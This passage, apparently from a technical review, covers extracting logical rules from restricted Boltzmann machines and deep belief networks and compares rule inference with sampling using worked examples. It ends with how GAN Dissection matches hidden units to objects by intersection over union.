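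Getting formulas about pixels alone requires eliminating the hidden units. The work for each hidden unit grows exponentially with the number of pixels connected to it, and in an RBM each hidden unit is connected to every pixel. The resulting formulas would also be hard to read. *Activation Functions, Statistics and Learning of Higher-Order Interactions in Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (2026) describes how summing out the hidden layer leaves interactions among pairs of visible units, triples, and so on up to the whole set.

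Confidence rules keep the hidden units and give each one a single rule, but the result is not exact. Tran describes an exact alternative that gives each unit a separate rule for every possible image. Each rule's confidence value is 1 + exp(Σ_i w_i x_i), which is the unit's factor in the formula for p(x) with the bias left out. On MNIST, this would take 2^784 rules per unit, or about 10^236.

An earlier system by de Penning and colleagues (2011) obtained its rules by sampling. Applied to an RBM, it would switch on one hidden unit and compute each pixel's probability of being on. Pixels with a probability above a threshold such as 0.5 would enter the rule as plain literals and the rest as negated ones, so every rule would include every pixel. Tran and d'Avila Garcez's method uses only the weights and can leave pixels out.

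### Fitting a rule to a unit's weights

A hidden unit has a weight w_i for each pixel i. The rule replaces all these weights with one size c and a sign s_i for each pixel, which is 1 for a plain literal, −1 for a negated one and 0 for a pixel that the rule leaves out. Tran and d'Avila Garcez choose c and the signs to minimise the squared error:

L = Σ_i (w_i − c s_i)²

For a given set of signs, the best c is where the derivative is zero:

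Σ_i 2(w_i − c s_i) s_i = 0, so c = Σ_i w_i s_i / Σ_i s_i²

The denominator is the number of pixels in the rule. If each pixel's sign in the rule matches the sign of its weight, the numerator is the sum of the pixels' absolute weights, so c is their mean absolute weight.

For a given c, each pixel adds (|w_i| − c)² to the error if it is included with the correct sign, (|w_i| + c)² if it is included with the wrong sign, and w_i² if it is left out. The wrong sign always gives the largest error. Including the pixel with the correct sign is better than leaving it out when (|w_i| − c)² < w_i², which simplifies to |w_i| > c/2.

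These two results give the algorithm:

1. Put every pixel in the rule, with the sign of its weight.
2. Set c to the mean absolute weight of the pixels in the rule.
3. Remove every pixel whose absolute weight is c/2 or less.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until c stops changing.

Suppose a unit has weights 4, −3, 1.2 and 0.2. The mean absolute weight is 2.1, and the last pixel is removed because 0.2 is below half the mean, 1.05. The mean for the remaining three is about 2.73, and the third pixel is removed because 1.2 is below 1.37. The mean is now 3.5 and both remaining weights are above 1.75 in absolute value, so the rule is 3.5 : h ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2.

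No step increases the error, but the algorithm can stop too early. With one weight of 10 and nine weights of 1, the first mean is 1.9. Every weight is above half the mean (0.95), so the algorithm keeps all ten pixels, with a squared error of 72.9. A rule containing only the first pixel, with c = 10, would have an error of 9 and would much better describe a unit that depends mainly on one pixel. Tran acknowledges not having studied whether the method is optimal.

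The extraction is fast. Tran and d'Avila Garcez give its running time as O(I × J) for I visible and J hidden units, so the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. For 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, that is 392,000 weights, whereas trying every input would take time proportional to 2^I. The O(I × J) figure covers a single pass through steps 2 and 3. Each further pass removes at least one pixel or ends the search, so the number of passes can't greatly exceed the number of pixels, and the total is still tiny compared with 2^784.

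### The XOR example

Tran and d'Avila Garcez demonstrated the algorithm on exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They trained an RBM with ten hidden units on the four rows of the truth table, using visible units x1 and x2 for the inputs and x3 for the answer. The ten extracted rules contain five different conjunctions.

| Conjunction | Hidden units, with confidence values | Total | Agrees with XOR? |
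|---|---|---|---|
| ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3 | h9 (6.540), h10 (4.868) | 11.408 | Yes |
| x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3 | h1 (1.340), h2 (2.970), h5 (2.481), h7 (2.544) | 9.335 | Yes |
| ¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ x3 | h3 (6.165), h6 (1.677) | 7.842 | Yes |
| x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 | h8 (7.355) | 7.355 | Yes |
| ¬x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 | h4 (0.158) | 0.158 | No |

The rules recover all four rows, and the only wrong conjunction has by far the lowest confidence. To predict a missing value, one sums the confidences of the conjunctions that are true under each possible value and chooses the value with the larger total. If x1 is false and x2 is true, the total is 7.842 for x3 true and 0.158 for x3 false. (Tran's table has 8.00 and 0 because it wrongly counts h4 towards x3 being true, but the prediction is the same.) The same rules can predict x1 from x2 and x3 without retraining, since the RBM treats all visible units alike.

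XOR is an unusually favourable case. It has only eight possible inputs, and every rule contains all three variables, so each conjunction picks out exactly one input.

### Inference from the bottom up

Pixels can be grey, and in a DBN the results from one layer's rules become the inputs to the next. Tran and d'Avila Garcez therefore calculate a number for each hidden unit instead of checking whether its conjunction is true:

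value of h = c × (sum of the plain literals' values − sum of the negated literals' values)

A missing input gets the midpoint of its range, which is 0.5 for a pixel. For the rule 1.5 : h ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3, with x1 and x3 on and x2 missing, the result is 1.5 × (1 + 1 − 0.5) = 2.25. The sigmoid function then turns 2.25 into about 0.90 for use in the next layer. The result would be 3 if x2 were known to be off and 1.5 if it were known to be on.

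This is the ordinary calculation of a unit's input, with simplified weights and no bias. Tran and d'Avila Garcez omit biases for simplicity and say that including them is easy. But a conjunction needs a threshold, which the bias supplies. Tran shows how to build a hidden unit from a rule, and for this example a bias of −2.25 works. The total input is then 0.75 when all three literals hold and −0.75 or less otherwise. Without the bias, the total is 1.5 when only pixel 1 is on, and the unit is on 82% of the time even though the conjunction is false.

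The XOR network also shows the problem. When Tran and d'Avila Garcez treat x3 as a separate output layer, the algorithm gives new rules for the hidden units in terms of x1 and x2, and this rule for x3:

5.720 : x3 ↔ h1 ∧ h2 ∧ h3 ∧ ¬h4 ∧ h5 ∧ h6 ∧ h7 ∧ ¬h8 ∧ ¬h9 ∧ ¬h10

The rule makes sense only as a weighted vote. As a logical statement, it can never be true, because it requires both h1 and h3. h1 is equivalent to x1 ∧ ¬x2 and h3 to ¬x1 ∧ x2, which contradict each other.

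Tran and d'Avila Garcez write that x3 gets a high value when exactly one input is true and not otherwise. Applying the formula above to their published rules, with a sigmoid between the layers as Tran specifies, does not give this result. The value of x3 is 13.0 when only x1 is true, 8.6 when both are true, 5.7 when neither is, and 4.0 when only x2 is true. The last value should be one of the two highest. Without biases, h9, whose rule is ¬x1 ∧ ¬x2, gets only 0.5 when both inputs are false, even though this fully satisfies its conjunction. Unit h1 gets at least as much when both inputs are true and its own conjunction is false. Restoring the biases would probably correct this.

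### How much accuracy the rules keep

To test the rules on images, Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained RBMs and extracted a rule for every hidden unit. They then trained a support vector machine (SVM) to classify the images, using either the RBM's hidden-unit values or the values calculated from the rules. Each result is the mean of ten runs with 500 hidden units.

| Dataset | Accuracy with RBM features | Accuracy with rule features |
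|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 98.553% | 98.530% |
| TiCC handwritten letters | 94.851% | 94.711% |
| Yale faces | 95.000% | 94.333% |

On MNIST the difference is about two images in 10,000. The rules also take up much less memory than the RBM's weights, because each literal needs only two bits. Tran calculates 816,000 bits for the rules and about 25 million for the weights.

This is good evidence that the rules work as a compressed network, but much weaker evidence that each rule describes its own hidden unit. The SVM receives 500 numbers and learns how to use them, so it needs only the set as a whole to preserve the differences between digits. Randomly assigning the 500 rules to the wrong hidden units and retraining the SVM would give exactly the same accuracy, because this type of SVM depends only on the distances between images, which don't change when the features are reordered. A direct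 test would compare each rule's value with the activity of its own unit, image by image.

MNIST is also an easy test. Tran found that an SVM trained on the full training set performed only slightly better with RBM features or rule features than with raw pixels.

The rules did worse when they had to classify digits without an SVM. Tran and d'Avila Garcez trained 155 DBNs, each with hidden layers of 500 and 1,000 units and ten label units, on 20,000 MNIST images, then replaced each entire network with rules. On average, the rules were 15.3% less accurate than the networks. For this result, the top layer was written as a separate rule for each pair of a hidden unit and a label, or 10,000 rules. Using one long rule per label reduced accuracy further.

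Tran and d'Avila Garcez suggest that errors build up as each layer's approximate values feed into the next. The survey *Neural-Symbolic Computing* (2019) likewise describes extracting conjunctions as fast and effective in a DBN's first layer but less accurate in higher layers. This is a serious limitation because higher-layer units are the hardest to visualise from weights.

They reduced the average loss to 9.3% by letting the rules influence training. After every pass through the training data, they extracted rules, measured the rules' error on held-out images, and lowered the network's learning rate if that error had risen. This produces networks that are easier to approximate with rules, but it does not give a better description of a network that already exists.

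Fidelity is how often the rules give the same answer as the network, whether or not that answer is right. It differs from accuracy because the rules and the network can make the same number of mistakes on different images. But if the rules are less accurate than the network, the two must disagree on at least enough images to account for the difference in accuracy.

### Can anyone read the rules?

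Tran's most readable rules come from a dataset of 1,728 cars. Each car has six properties, such as price, safety and number of seats, and a label from "unacceptable" to "very good". One hidden unit gives "safety is low ∧ the car is unacceptable", and another gives "can carry 2 people ∧ the car is unacceptable". Longer rules are still clear. One describes a good car with low buying and maintenance prices, four seats, a big boot and medium safety.

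The best rule set classified 80.25% of the training examples correctly, compared with 91.32% for the RBM. For each property, Tran kept only the value with the highest positive weight, which shortens the rules but discards the unit's response to the other values. The readable rules therefore missed much of what the network had learned, even though the data had only six properties.

A rule for an MNIST unit is much longer. If the unit's 784 weights followed a bell curve centred on zero, the algorithm would keep about 54% of them, or 424 pixels, and the error would be about 19% of the sum of the squared weights. Trained weights are often more uneven, which would shorten the rule, but it could easily still have a hundred literals.

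A conjunction of 424 pixels is too long to understand as a sentence, and it would hardly ever be true. Even if each literal held independently for 99% of the images that the unit responds to, all 424 would hold for only about 1.4% of them. In practice, the rule is a template that images match to varying degrees.

Tran displays such rules as pictures, with plain literals in white, negated ones dark and missing pixels in grey. For a first-layer unit, this is the familiar weight image reduced to three shades, which makes the strong connections easier to see but adds no information. One layer up, the rule for the digit 0 joins more than twenty of these pictures with ∧, even with the negated ones left out, and the rule for the letter A joins about sixty.

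In the thesis, Tran writes "we do not make claims of interpretability" and evaluates the rules by their accuracy. Tran considers interpretability subjective, and would call an extraction justified if an expert could learn something new from the rules.

### Rules with a threshold

A hidden unit usually responds to many different inputs, which a single conjunction can't express. *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2020) instead uses M-of-N rules, which Towell and Shavlik applied to neural networks in 1993. An M-of-N rule is true when at least M of its N literals are true. For example, 2-of-{x1, x2, ¬x3} means (x1 ∧ x2) or (x1 ∧ ¬x3) or (x2 ∧ ¬x3). Such a rule is equivalent to a unit with equal-sized weights and a threshold, so M corresponds to the bias that the confidence rules left out.

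The method first picks a cut-off for each unit's activity, above which it counts as on. It sorts the inputs by the size of their weights and tries every rule that uses the N strongest, for every N and M. For each rule it calculates

loss = error + β × complexity

The error is how often the rule disagrees with the hidden unit on a set of images, a direct comparison that the SVM results lack. The complexity depends on the rule's length with all its conjunctions written out, and β sets how much length counts against the rule. For one unit in a network trained on pictures of clothing, increasing β changed the best rule from 5-of-13 to 3-of-4 to 1-of-1, while the error grew about fivefold. Written out in full, the 5-of-13 rule would need 1,287 conjunctions of five literals each, while the 3-of-4 rule would need four conjunctions of three literals each.

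Odense and d'Avila Garcez tested this on convolutional networks that classify MNIST digits. In the inner layers they often found no rule that was both short and accurate, and the third layer, with 128 units, was the hardest. They think many inputs there matter too little individually to include in a rule but have a large effect together. This conclusion is tentative because their search considers only the strongest inputs and could miss a better combination when inputs are correlated.

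The final layer, which chooses the digit, was much easier to describe with rules. Its rules matched the network 99.6% of the time with no penalty on length, and 98.7% with a penalty that made them far simpler. Of the networks tested, the closest to an image generator was one whose earlier layers were trained as an autoencoder instead of a classifier. The search found no accurate rules of any length for that network's final layer.

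Even the successful rules describe familiar labels in terms of hidden units whose meaning isn't known in advance. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example from NeSyFOLD, a system that extracts rules from image classifiers. Under one of its raw rules, an image shows a kitchen if filter 54 is active and filter 3 is not. The rule is short and precise, but a person still has to find out what each filter responds to, probably by looking at pictures.

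### Rule extraction in 2025 and 2026

Some of the same researchers have since worked on the reverse problem of building a network from logical rules. In *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025) note that earlier methods of extracting rules from RBMs, including the one in *Deep Logic Networks*, have no proof of soundness, which would guarantee that the rules and the network agree. They start from a logical formula and build an RBM that provably assigns its lowest energy to the combinations of truth values that make the formula true. Each hidden unit's meaning is known because a person specified it, so the method doesn't help interpret units that acquired their roles in training.

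*Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (2026) also favours designing networks that can be read directly as formulas, arguing that extracting rules after training leaves an "irreducible fidelity gap". This is too strong as a general claim, because the gap comes from requiring the rules to be short. Tran's construction, which has one rule per image, leaves no gap but is too long to write out.

*NeuroRule* (2026) evolves sets of rules to imitate a network's overall behaviour, ignoring its hidden units. Keeping the rules short is a secondary goal. Such rules might predict the network's outputs very well without describing any unit inside it.

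Research on rules in modern image generators has also examined their outputs. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (2025) trained diffusion models on artificial images whose features obey known relationships, then measured the same features in the generated images. The models mostly learned the coarse relationships but violated the precise ones. A confidence rule for a hidden unit in such a model would have to account for activity that changes between denoising steps and for inputs that are unlabelled hidden units.

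## Rule inference and sampling compared on one network

Rules extracted from a network can also generate images, because inference can run from a label or hidden unit down to the pixels as well as up. In *Knowledge Extraction from DBNs for Images*, presented at a 2013 IJCAI workshop, Tran and d'Avila Garcez generated images this way from a deep belief network (DBN) trained on MNIST and showed them beside digits sampled from the same network.

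### Partial and complete models

Tran and d'Avila Garcez write a hidden unit's rule in one of two ways. A partial model keeps the sign of every weight but only one number for the whole unit. A complete model also keeps the size of every weight. For a unit with weights 5, −3 and −7, the partial model is

15 : h ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ ¬x3

and the complete model is the same rule with the list [5, 3, 7] attached. The confidence value, 15, is the sum of the absolute weights. In their later work it is the mean, and the algorithm also drops pixels with weak weights, which the 2013 version keeps.

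A partial model treats all of a unit's weights as equal. Weights of 5 and 5 give the rule 10 : h ↔ x1 ∧ x2, and so do weights of 9 and 1, although the second unit depends almost entirely on x1. The slides suggest that equal weights might help a network generalise, but the evidence is weak. In four tests that reused MNIST rules on other images, the complete model was more accurate twice, the partial model once, and they tied once.

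To go down from hidden units to pixels, one writes a rule for each pixel in terms of the hidden units. The pixel's value is then

f(c × Σ_j ± v_j h_j)

where v_j is the size attached to hidden unit j, the sign is minus for a negated literal, and f is either a step function or the sigmoid. Tran's thesis stores each size as the absolute weight divided by c. Multiplying by c restores the original weight, so with the sigmoid the pixel's value is σ(Σ_j w_ij h_j). The network's own formula is σ(Σ_j w_ij h_j + a_i). Apart from the bias a_i, a complete model is the network's deterministic downward pass in logical notation. (The 2013 example lists undivided weights. Taken literally, the formula would then multiply a total by an extra 15, and nearly every grey pixel would turn black or white.)

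The slides also include a way to keep the pixel biases. In an XOR example with three hidden units, the units' rules cover three of the four rows of the truth table. The fourth row comes from the biases of the visible units, which are 4.52, −4.36 and 4.54. Tran and d'Avila Garcez write them as a rule with "true" in place of a hidden unit:

13 : true ↔ x1 ∧ ¬x2 ∧ x3

When all three hidden units are off, x1 and x3 are each on 99% of the time and x2 is on 1% of the time. The usual result, with x1 and x3 on and x2 off, is the missing row. No hidden unit represents that row, so a gallery with one picture per hidden unit would leave it out.

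### Digits from labels

The DBN in the digit experiment had the same hidden layers and label units as Hinton, Osindero and Teh's. Tran and d'Avila Garcez generated a digit with the network by starting from the digit's label and running inference up and down several times. They generated one with the rules by going down once through the complete model, using the sigmoid and no Gibbs sampling. The slides show the two rows of digits one above the other but give no measure of how well they match.

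Since the complete model contains the network's own weights, this mainly compares repeated sampling with a single deterministic pass. Any difference between the rows could come from the missing repetitions or the missing biases. A third row, from a single pass through the network with its biases, would have separated the two causes. A row from the partial model would have tested the rules that people might be able to read.

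The label units and the second layer of 500 units both connect to the 2,000 top units. Repetition matters during sampling because it lets the 500-unit and 2,000-unit layers adjust to each other, which tends to remove combinations of strokes that don't belong together. In a single pass from the label, each top unit responds to the label alone, and the resulting image is the same every time. If people write a digit in two ways, that image may well blend them, whereas a good sampler would sometimes produce one and sometimes the other.

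According to the slides, inference with the rules could also be random. With a complete model that includes all the biases, turning each unit on or off at random would reproduce the network's own sampling.

A label unit has a known meaning, so the experiment tests whether rules carry enough information to draw a digit, not whether a picture or a rule reveals the meaning of a hidden unit.

### Removing low-confidence units

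If the confidence value reflects how much a hidden unit contributes, removing the units with the lowest values should do little harm. Tran and d'Avila Garcez tested this on an RBM with 500 hidden units, removing low-confidence units until 382, then 212, then 145 remained. At each stage they passed images up to the hidden units and back down, and displayed the reconstructions. They also trained an SVM on the remaining units' values.

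Tran's thesis describes similar tests in more detail. With 500 hidden units and 10,000 training digits, removing the lowest-scoring units slightly improved the SVM's accuracy at first, and accuracy held up until more than half of the units were gone. Removing just the highest-scoring 10% reduced accuracy significantly. In an RBM with 1,000 hidden units, the best 600 gave 97.54% accuracy, compared with 97.34% for all of them. The weight images fit these results, as the 50 highest-scoring units in one RBM showed recognisable patterns, while the 50 lowest-scoring were mostly faded or noisy.

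This is good evidence that many low-confidence units are unnecessary for these tasks. But reconstruction is easier than generation because it starts from a real image, and units that matter little for reconstructing a digit could matter more for generating one from noise.

The ranking also favours units with many weak weights over those with a few strong ones. A stroke detector with weights of 5 on 20 pixels and 0 on the other 764 has a mean absolute weight of 0.13. A unit with a weight of 0.2 on every pixel scores higher, so pruning would remove the stroke detector first. The later extraction algorithm, which drops weak pixels before taking the mean, would give the stroke detector a confidence value of 5 and reverse the order.

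### Rules made from a downward pass

de Penning, Garcez and colleagues (2011), in *A Neural-Symbolic Cognitive Agent for Online Learning and Reasoning*, had already combined the two approaches by using the network's downward pass to write rules. Their network was an RBM with added connections through time, and its data came from a driving simulator. Five students each drove five test scenarios while the simulator recorded 43 measurements every 30 milliseconds, and three instructors scored the driving.

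To extract a rule, de Penning and colleagues set one hidden unit to 1 and the others to 0, then compute a value for each visible unit. If the weight to a visible unit is positive, the rule requires at least that value, and if it is negative, at most that value. They then pass all the visible values back to the hidden layer and use the probability that the hidden unit is on as the rule's confidence. One of their rules, which includes "gear ≥ 2" and "brake depression ≤ 49.5", has a confidence of 0.72.

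Tran's version for binary pixels uses a threshold such as 0.5 to choose between plain and negated literals. The result looks like a logical rule but comes from the image that the network would draw.

A hybrid rule can contradict a rule taken from the weights. The two-pixel RBM in the first section has one hidden unit, with a weight of 4 to pixel A and 2 to pixel B. The weights give the rule 3 : h ↔ A ∧ B. But pixel A has a bias of −8, so when the unit is on, A has only a 1.8% chance of ink, while B has a 73% chance. The hybrid rule is therefore h ↔ ¬A ∧ B. The rules differ because the image that activates the unit most strongly has ink at both pixels, but the image most likely to appear when the unit is on has ink only at B.

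Passing the hybrid pattern back up gives a confidence of only 27%, so the unit is usually off for the image that the rule equates with it. The unit's typical output is therefore a poor guide to what turns it on.

### A worked example with four pixels

The two-pixel RBM has only one hidden unit, so it can't show how other hidden units affect the results. The next example is an RBM with two hidden units and four pixels, and all its pixel biases are zero. Unit h1 has weights (4, 4, −4, 1) and a bias of 0. Unit h2 has weights (0, −6, 2, 2) and a bias of 3.

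The mean absolute weight of h1 is 3.25. Pixel 4's weight of 1 is less than half of that, so the extraction algorithm drops it. The mean of the remaining weights is 4, and the rule is

4 : h1 ↔ x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3

For a downward pass with h1 on and h2 off, the pixel probabilities are σ(4), σ(4), σ(−4) and σ(1), or (0.98, 0.98, 0.02, 0.73). Thresholding them at 0.5 gives the hybrid rule h1 ↔ x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 ∧ x4.

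If h1 is clamped on and h2 is free to change, we first need the probability that h2 is on. This comes from adding up exp(−E) over all 16 images for each state of h2:

h2 off: (1 + e^4)(1 + e^4)(1 + e^−4)(1 + e^1) ≈ 11,704

h2 on: e^3 (1 + e^4)(1 + e^−2)(1 + e^−2)(1 + e^3) ≈ 30,351

Each bracket covers one pixel. The 1 is the term for a blank pixel, and the exponential is the term for an inked one. The probability that h2 is on is 30,351 / (30,351 + 11,704), or 0.72. Averaging the pixel probabilities over both states of h2 gives the third row of the table. The last row shows the result of the same calculation with h1 clamped off.

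| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from the weights of h1 | on | on | off | not in the rule |
| h1 on, h2 off | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.73 |
| h1 on, h2 sampled | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.89 |
| h1 off, h2 sampled | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Pixel 2 changes from almost always inked to usually blank because unit h1 adds 4 to the pixel's total and h2 subtracts 6. With both on, the total is −2 and the chance of ink is 12%. With h1 on and h2 off, the chance is 98%. Since h2 is on 72% of the time, the average is 36%. The samples therefore fall into two groups, a larger one with pixel 2 mostly blank and a smaller one with it mostly inked. The mean image would hide this by showing a grey pixel.

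The difference can't be due to the chain getting stuck. With h1 clamped, h2 stays on for about 11 rounds of Gibbs sampling on average and off for about four, so even a short run would visit both groups many times.

The last row of the table partly supports the rule. With h1 off, pixel 2 has ink in only 0.5% of images. Turning h1 on makes ink there about 70 times as common, though the pixel still usually stays blank. The rule therefore gives the correct direction of h1's effect but misdescribes the images that occur when h1 is on.

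Pixel 4 is the opposite case. Leaving it out of the rule gives the better account of what h1 changes, because it has ink in 89% of the images with h1 on and 88% of those with h1 off. When h1 is off, h2 is nearly always on and raises the chance of ink there from 50% to 88%. Anyone looking at the samples with h1 on would probably count pixel 4 as part of what h1 represents. The rule's success here is partly luck, since the algorithm doesn't use h2. If h2 were permanently off, h1 would raise the chance of ink at pixel 4 from 50% to 73%, and the rule would still omit it.

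The conjunction is too strict a description of what turns h1 on. Because h1 has a bias of 0, it turns on at least 98% of the time when any two of the three literals are true. The 2-of-3 rule from the previous section, 2-of-{x1, x2, ¬x3}, describes it better. Pixel 4 also matters when the other pixels don't determine whether h1 is on. H1 is on 50% of the time for a blank image and 73% of the time if only pixel 4 has ink.

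Writing rules for the pixels instead of the hidden units shows the conflict. The weights to pixel 2 are 4 and −6, which gives the rule 5 : x2 ↔ h1 ∧ ¬h2. The rule for h1 alone gives no reason to expect h2 to affect this pixel.

### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ in what they leave out, and so they answer different questions about a hidden unit.

| Method | Random? | Uses pixel biases? | Other hidden units | Weight sizes | Question |
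|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial rule | No | No | Ignores them | One size per unit | Which pixels does the unit affect most, and in which direction? |
| Downward pass from one unit | No | Yes | Sets them to 0 | Keeps them | What would the network draw with only this unit on? |
| Hybrid rule | No | Yes | Sets them to 0 | Uses them, then keeps only on or off | Which pixels would probably have ink with only this unit on? |
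| Clamped sampling | Yes | Yes | Samples them | Keeps them | Which images occur when this unit is on? |

A complete model is similar to the downward pass, except that it omits the pixel biases unless one adds them as a separate rule. Many MNIST pixels are nearly always blank because of their biases. If such a pixel has weights near zero, a pass without biases makes it mid-grey, since σ(0) is 0.5.

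Extracting rules takes much less computation than sampling. In an RBM with 784 pixels and 500 hidden units, one pass of the extraction algorithm handles 392,000 weights and covers every unit. A single round of Gibbs sampling uses each weight twice. Taking 20 images for each hidden unit, with 100 rounds between images, requires about 784 billion multiplications, or two million times the number of weights. A modern graphics processor can do this easily, so for a network of this size the difference in computation is a weak reason to prefer rules.

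Sampling also adds noise. With 20 independent samples, the estimate for pixel 2 in the worked example could easily fall between 0.15 and 0.57, and thresholding it at 0.5 would sometimes give the wrong literal. Drawing more samples reduces this error, but no amount of computation reduces the error from leaving out h2.

A deterministic pass has a further problem in deeper networks, where it feeds probabilities into the next layer as if they were activities. If h2 were fixed at 0.72 instead of being on 72% of the time, pixel 2 would get σ(4 − 6 × 0.72), or about 0.42, instead of the correct average of 0.36. This error is small, but each further layer adds its own. Tran and d'Avila Garcez suspected that errors were building up in this way when their rules lost accuracy in whole DBNs.

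In the worked example, the most informative way to see what a unit contributes was to compare samples with h1 clamped on to samples with h1 clamped off. This comparison takes account of biases and other units, and it removes whatever would be there anyway, such as most of the ink at pixel 4. It still includes indirect effects. Clamping h1 on reduces the time h2 is on from 99% to 72%, which explains part of the change at pixels 2 and 3.

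### Logical Boltzmann Machines

One way to check these methods is to use a network whose hidden units have known meanings. Tran's thesis shows how to build an RBM from a logical formula, and Tran and d'Avila Garcez later developed this approach under the name Logical Boltzmann Machines. The construction has three steps:

1. Rewrite the formula as a list of conjunctions joined by "or", such that no two of them can be true at once.
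2. Create one hidden unit for each conjunction, with a weight of 1 to every plain literal and −1 to every negated one.
3. Set the unit's bias to ε − T, where T is the number of plain literals and ε is a number between 0 and 1.

With ε = 0.5, the hidden unit for the conjunction x1 ∧ x2 ∧ ¬x3 has a bias of −1.5. Its total input is 0.5 when the conjunction is true and −0.5 or less when it is false. If each hidden unit takes the state with lower energy, the network's energy is −0.5 for every assignment that makes the formula true and 0 for all others. XOR needs four hidden units, one for each row of its truth table.

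All the methods work on this network if the weights are large enough. When every weight and bias in the XOR network is multiplied by 10, the extraction algorithm recovers each conjunction exactly. A downward pass from one unit gives the same pattern, with every probability within 0.01% of 0 or 1. When the unit is clamped on and the others are free, more than 99.9% of samples match its conjunction.

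Rule inference and sampling agree on a Logical Boltzmann Machine because its conjunctions exclude each other, so two units are almost never on together and can't compete as h1 and h2 do. Ordinary training doesn't impose this exclusion, so a method's success on a Logical Boltzmann Machine is weak evidence that it will work on a trained network. If a method fails on one, it probably contains a mistake.

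Stacking such RBMs causes a different problem. Tran builds a DBN for the formula x1 ∧ x2 ∧ (x3 ⊕ x4), where ⊕ means exclusive or. Without confidence values, the network gives low energy to the assignment with all four inputs true, although this makes the formula false. Tran fixes this by giving the lower layer's rules a confidence value of 10^−10 and the top layer's rules 10^10. The energies then match the formula almost exactly.

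However, a lower-layer unit whose weights are 10^−10 has practically no effect on the visible units. Switching it on leaves each of them at a probability of 50%, so a downward pass gives an even grey and sampling gives random specks. The rule for one of these units, h ↔ x1 ∧ x2, is correct by construction, but its picture shows no pattern because a clear picture needs large weights and not just the right signs, which are enough for a rule.

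### Pictures drawn from convolutional rules

A rule can also list several alternative patterns. Burkhardt, Brugger and colleagues (2020) drew pictures of such rules in *Rule Extraction from Binary Neural Networks with Convolutional Rules for Model Validation*. Their networks classify images instead of generating them, so the pictures show only what turns a unit on.

The method converts each image to pure black and white dots and uses networks whose layers output only on or off. For each convolutional filter, it searches for a formula made of k conjunctions joined by "or". The search starts from a random formula, picks an example on which the formula and the filter disagree, and changes a conjunction so that they agree on it. If 600 steps bring no improvement, the search restarts from a new random formula. The literals refer to positions within the filter, so the same rule applies wherever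 the filter moves on the image.

Each conjunction becomes one picture in white, black and grey, much like Tran's pictures of rules. With few conjunctions, the pictures often highlighted a single pixel, which may be enough to separate one digit from the rest but gives a viewer very little information. Burkhardt and colleagues therefore used 150 conjunctions, added their pictures together and rescaled the sum. On MNIST, the resulting images look like typical digits and are easier to recognise than the filter's own weights. The filter covered the whole image in this test, and smaller filters gave no interpretable pictures.

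Adding the pictures together no longer shows that they are alternatives. One of the paper's small examples, (x6 ∧ ¬x8) ∨ x9 on a 3 by 3 grid, has one picture with pixel 6 white and pixel 8 black, and another with pixel 9 white. Their sum looks the same as the picture of x6 ∧ ¬x8 ∧ x9, which requires all three conditions. Averaging clamped samples can similarly blend two kinds of image into one that the network never produces.

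The summed pictures may also look like digits partly because the search fits the formula to the filter's responses on MNIST digits. When the search adjusts a conjunction to cover a digit, it removes the literals that the digit contradicts. The remaining literals tend to agree with real digits, even at pixels where the filter has little weight. A picture of the weights contains no such information about the dataset, so being harder to recognise doesn't make it less accurate. Burkhardt and colleagues measured how often their rules agreed with the network's classifications, but that test applies only to the formulas, because a summed picture makes no predictions.

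## Finding and switching units in a generative adversarial network

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau and colleagues switched hidden units on and off and compared the resulting images, as in the four-pixel example. They did this in GANs, which produced the most realistic synthetic photographs of the time. Two years later, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) updated the method and also applied it to a network that classifies scenes.

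Both papers study Progressive GANs, which turn 512 random numbers into a 256 by 256 pixel image through 15 convolutional layers. Each generator was trained on photographs of one kind of scene, such as churches, kitchens or bedrooms. Many of the experiments used the fourth layer, which has 512 units (channels). Each unit produces an 8 by 8 grid of values, so one value corresponds to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the image.

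### Matching units to objects

Bau and colleagues first looked for units whose activity lines up with one kind of object in the finished image. For a given unit and object, the procedure is:

1. Generate an image and record the unit's grid of values.
2. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image, filling in the gaps by interpolation.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged grid is above a threshold.
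4. Run a segmentation network, which labels each pixel with what it shows, on the same image.
5. Repeat for many images and compare the marked pixels with those labelled as the object.

The score is the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = (average number of pixels both marked and labelled) / (average number of pixels marked, labelled or both)

Suppose a unit marks 10,000 pixels of an image, a tree covers 12,000, and 6,000 pixels belong to both regions. The union is 10,000 + 12,000 − 6,000 = 16,000 pixels, so the intersection over union (IoU) is 6,000 / 16,000 = 0.375. If the unit also marks 4,000 pixels of a second image that has no trees, the union over both images grows to 20,000 and the IoU falls to 0.30. Each unit gets the label of the object with the highest IoU.

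IoU penalises labels that are too broad or too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active only for the dogs and the cat. The label "pet" scores 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5. They tested 18 ways of scoring labels, and IoU was one of five whose scores reliably fell when they removed correct labels or added extra ones.

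The score also depends on the threshold. In 2018, Bau and colleagues chose a threshold for each pair of unit and object, so that the marked region gave as much information as possible about where the object was. In 2020 they used one threshold per unit, set so that 1% of all positions exceed it. This is simpler, but it limits the score. If an object covers 10% of all pixels, a unit that marks 1% of them can't score above 0.1, however well it tracks the object. The 2020 paper counts a unit as a match if it scores above 0.04, so no unit can match an object that covers more than a quarter of the pixels.

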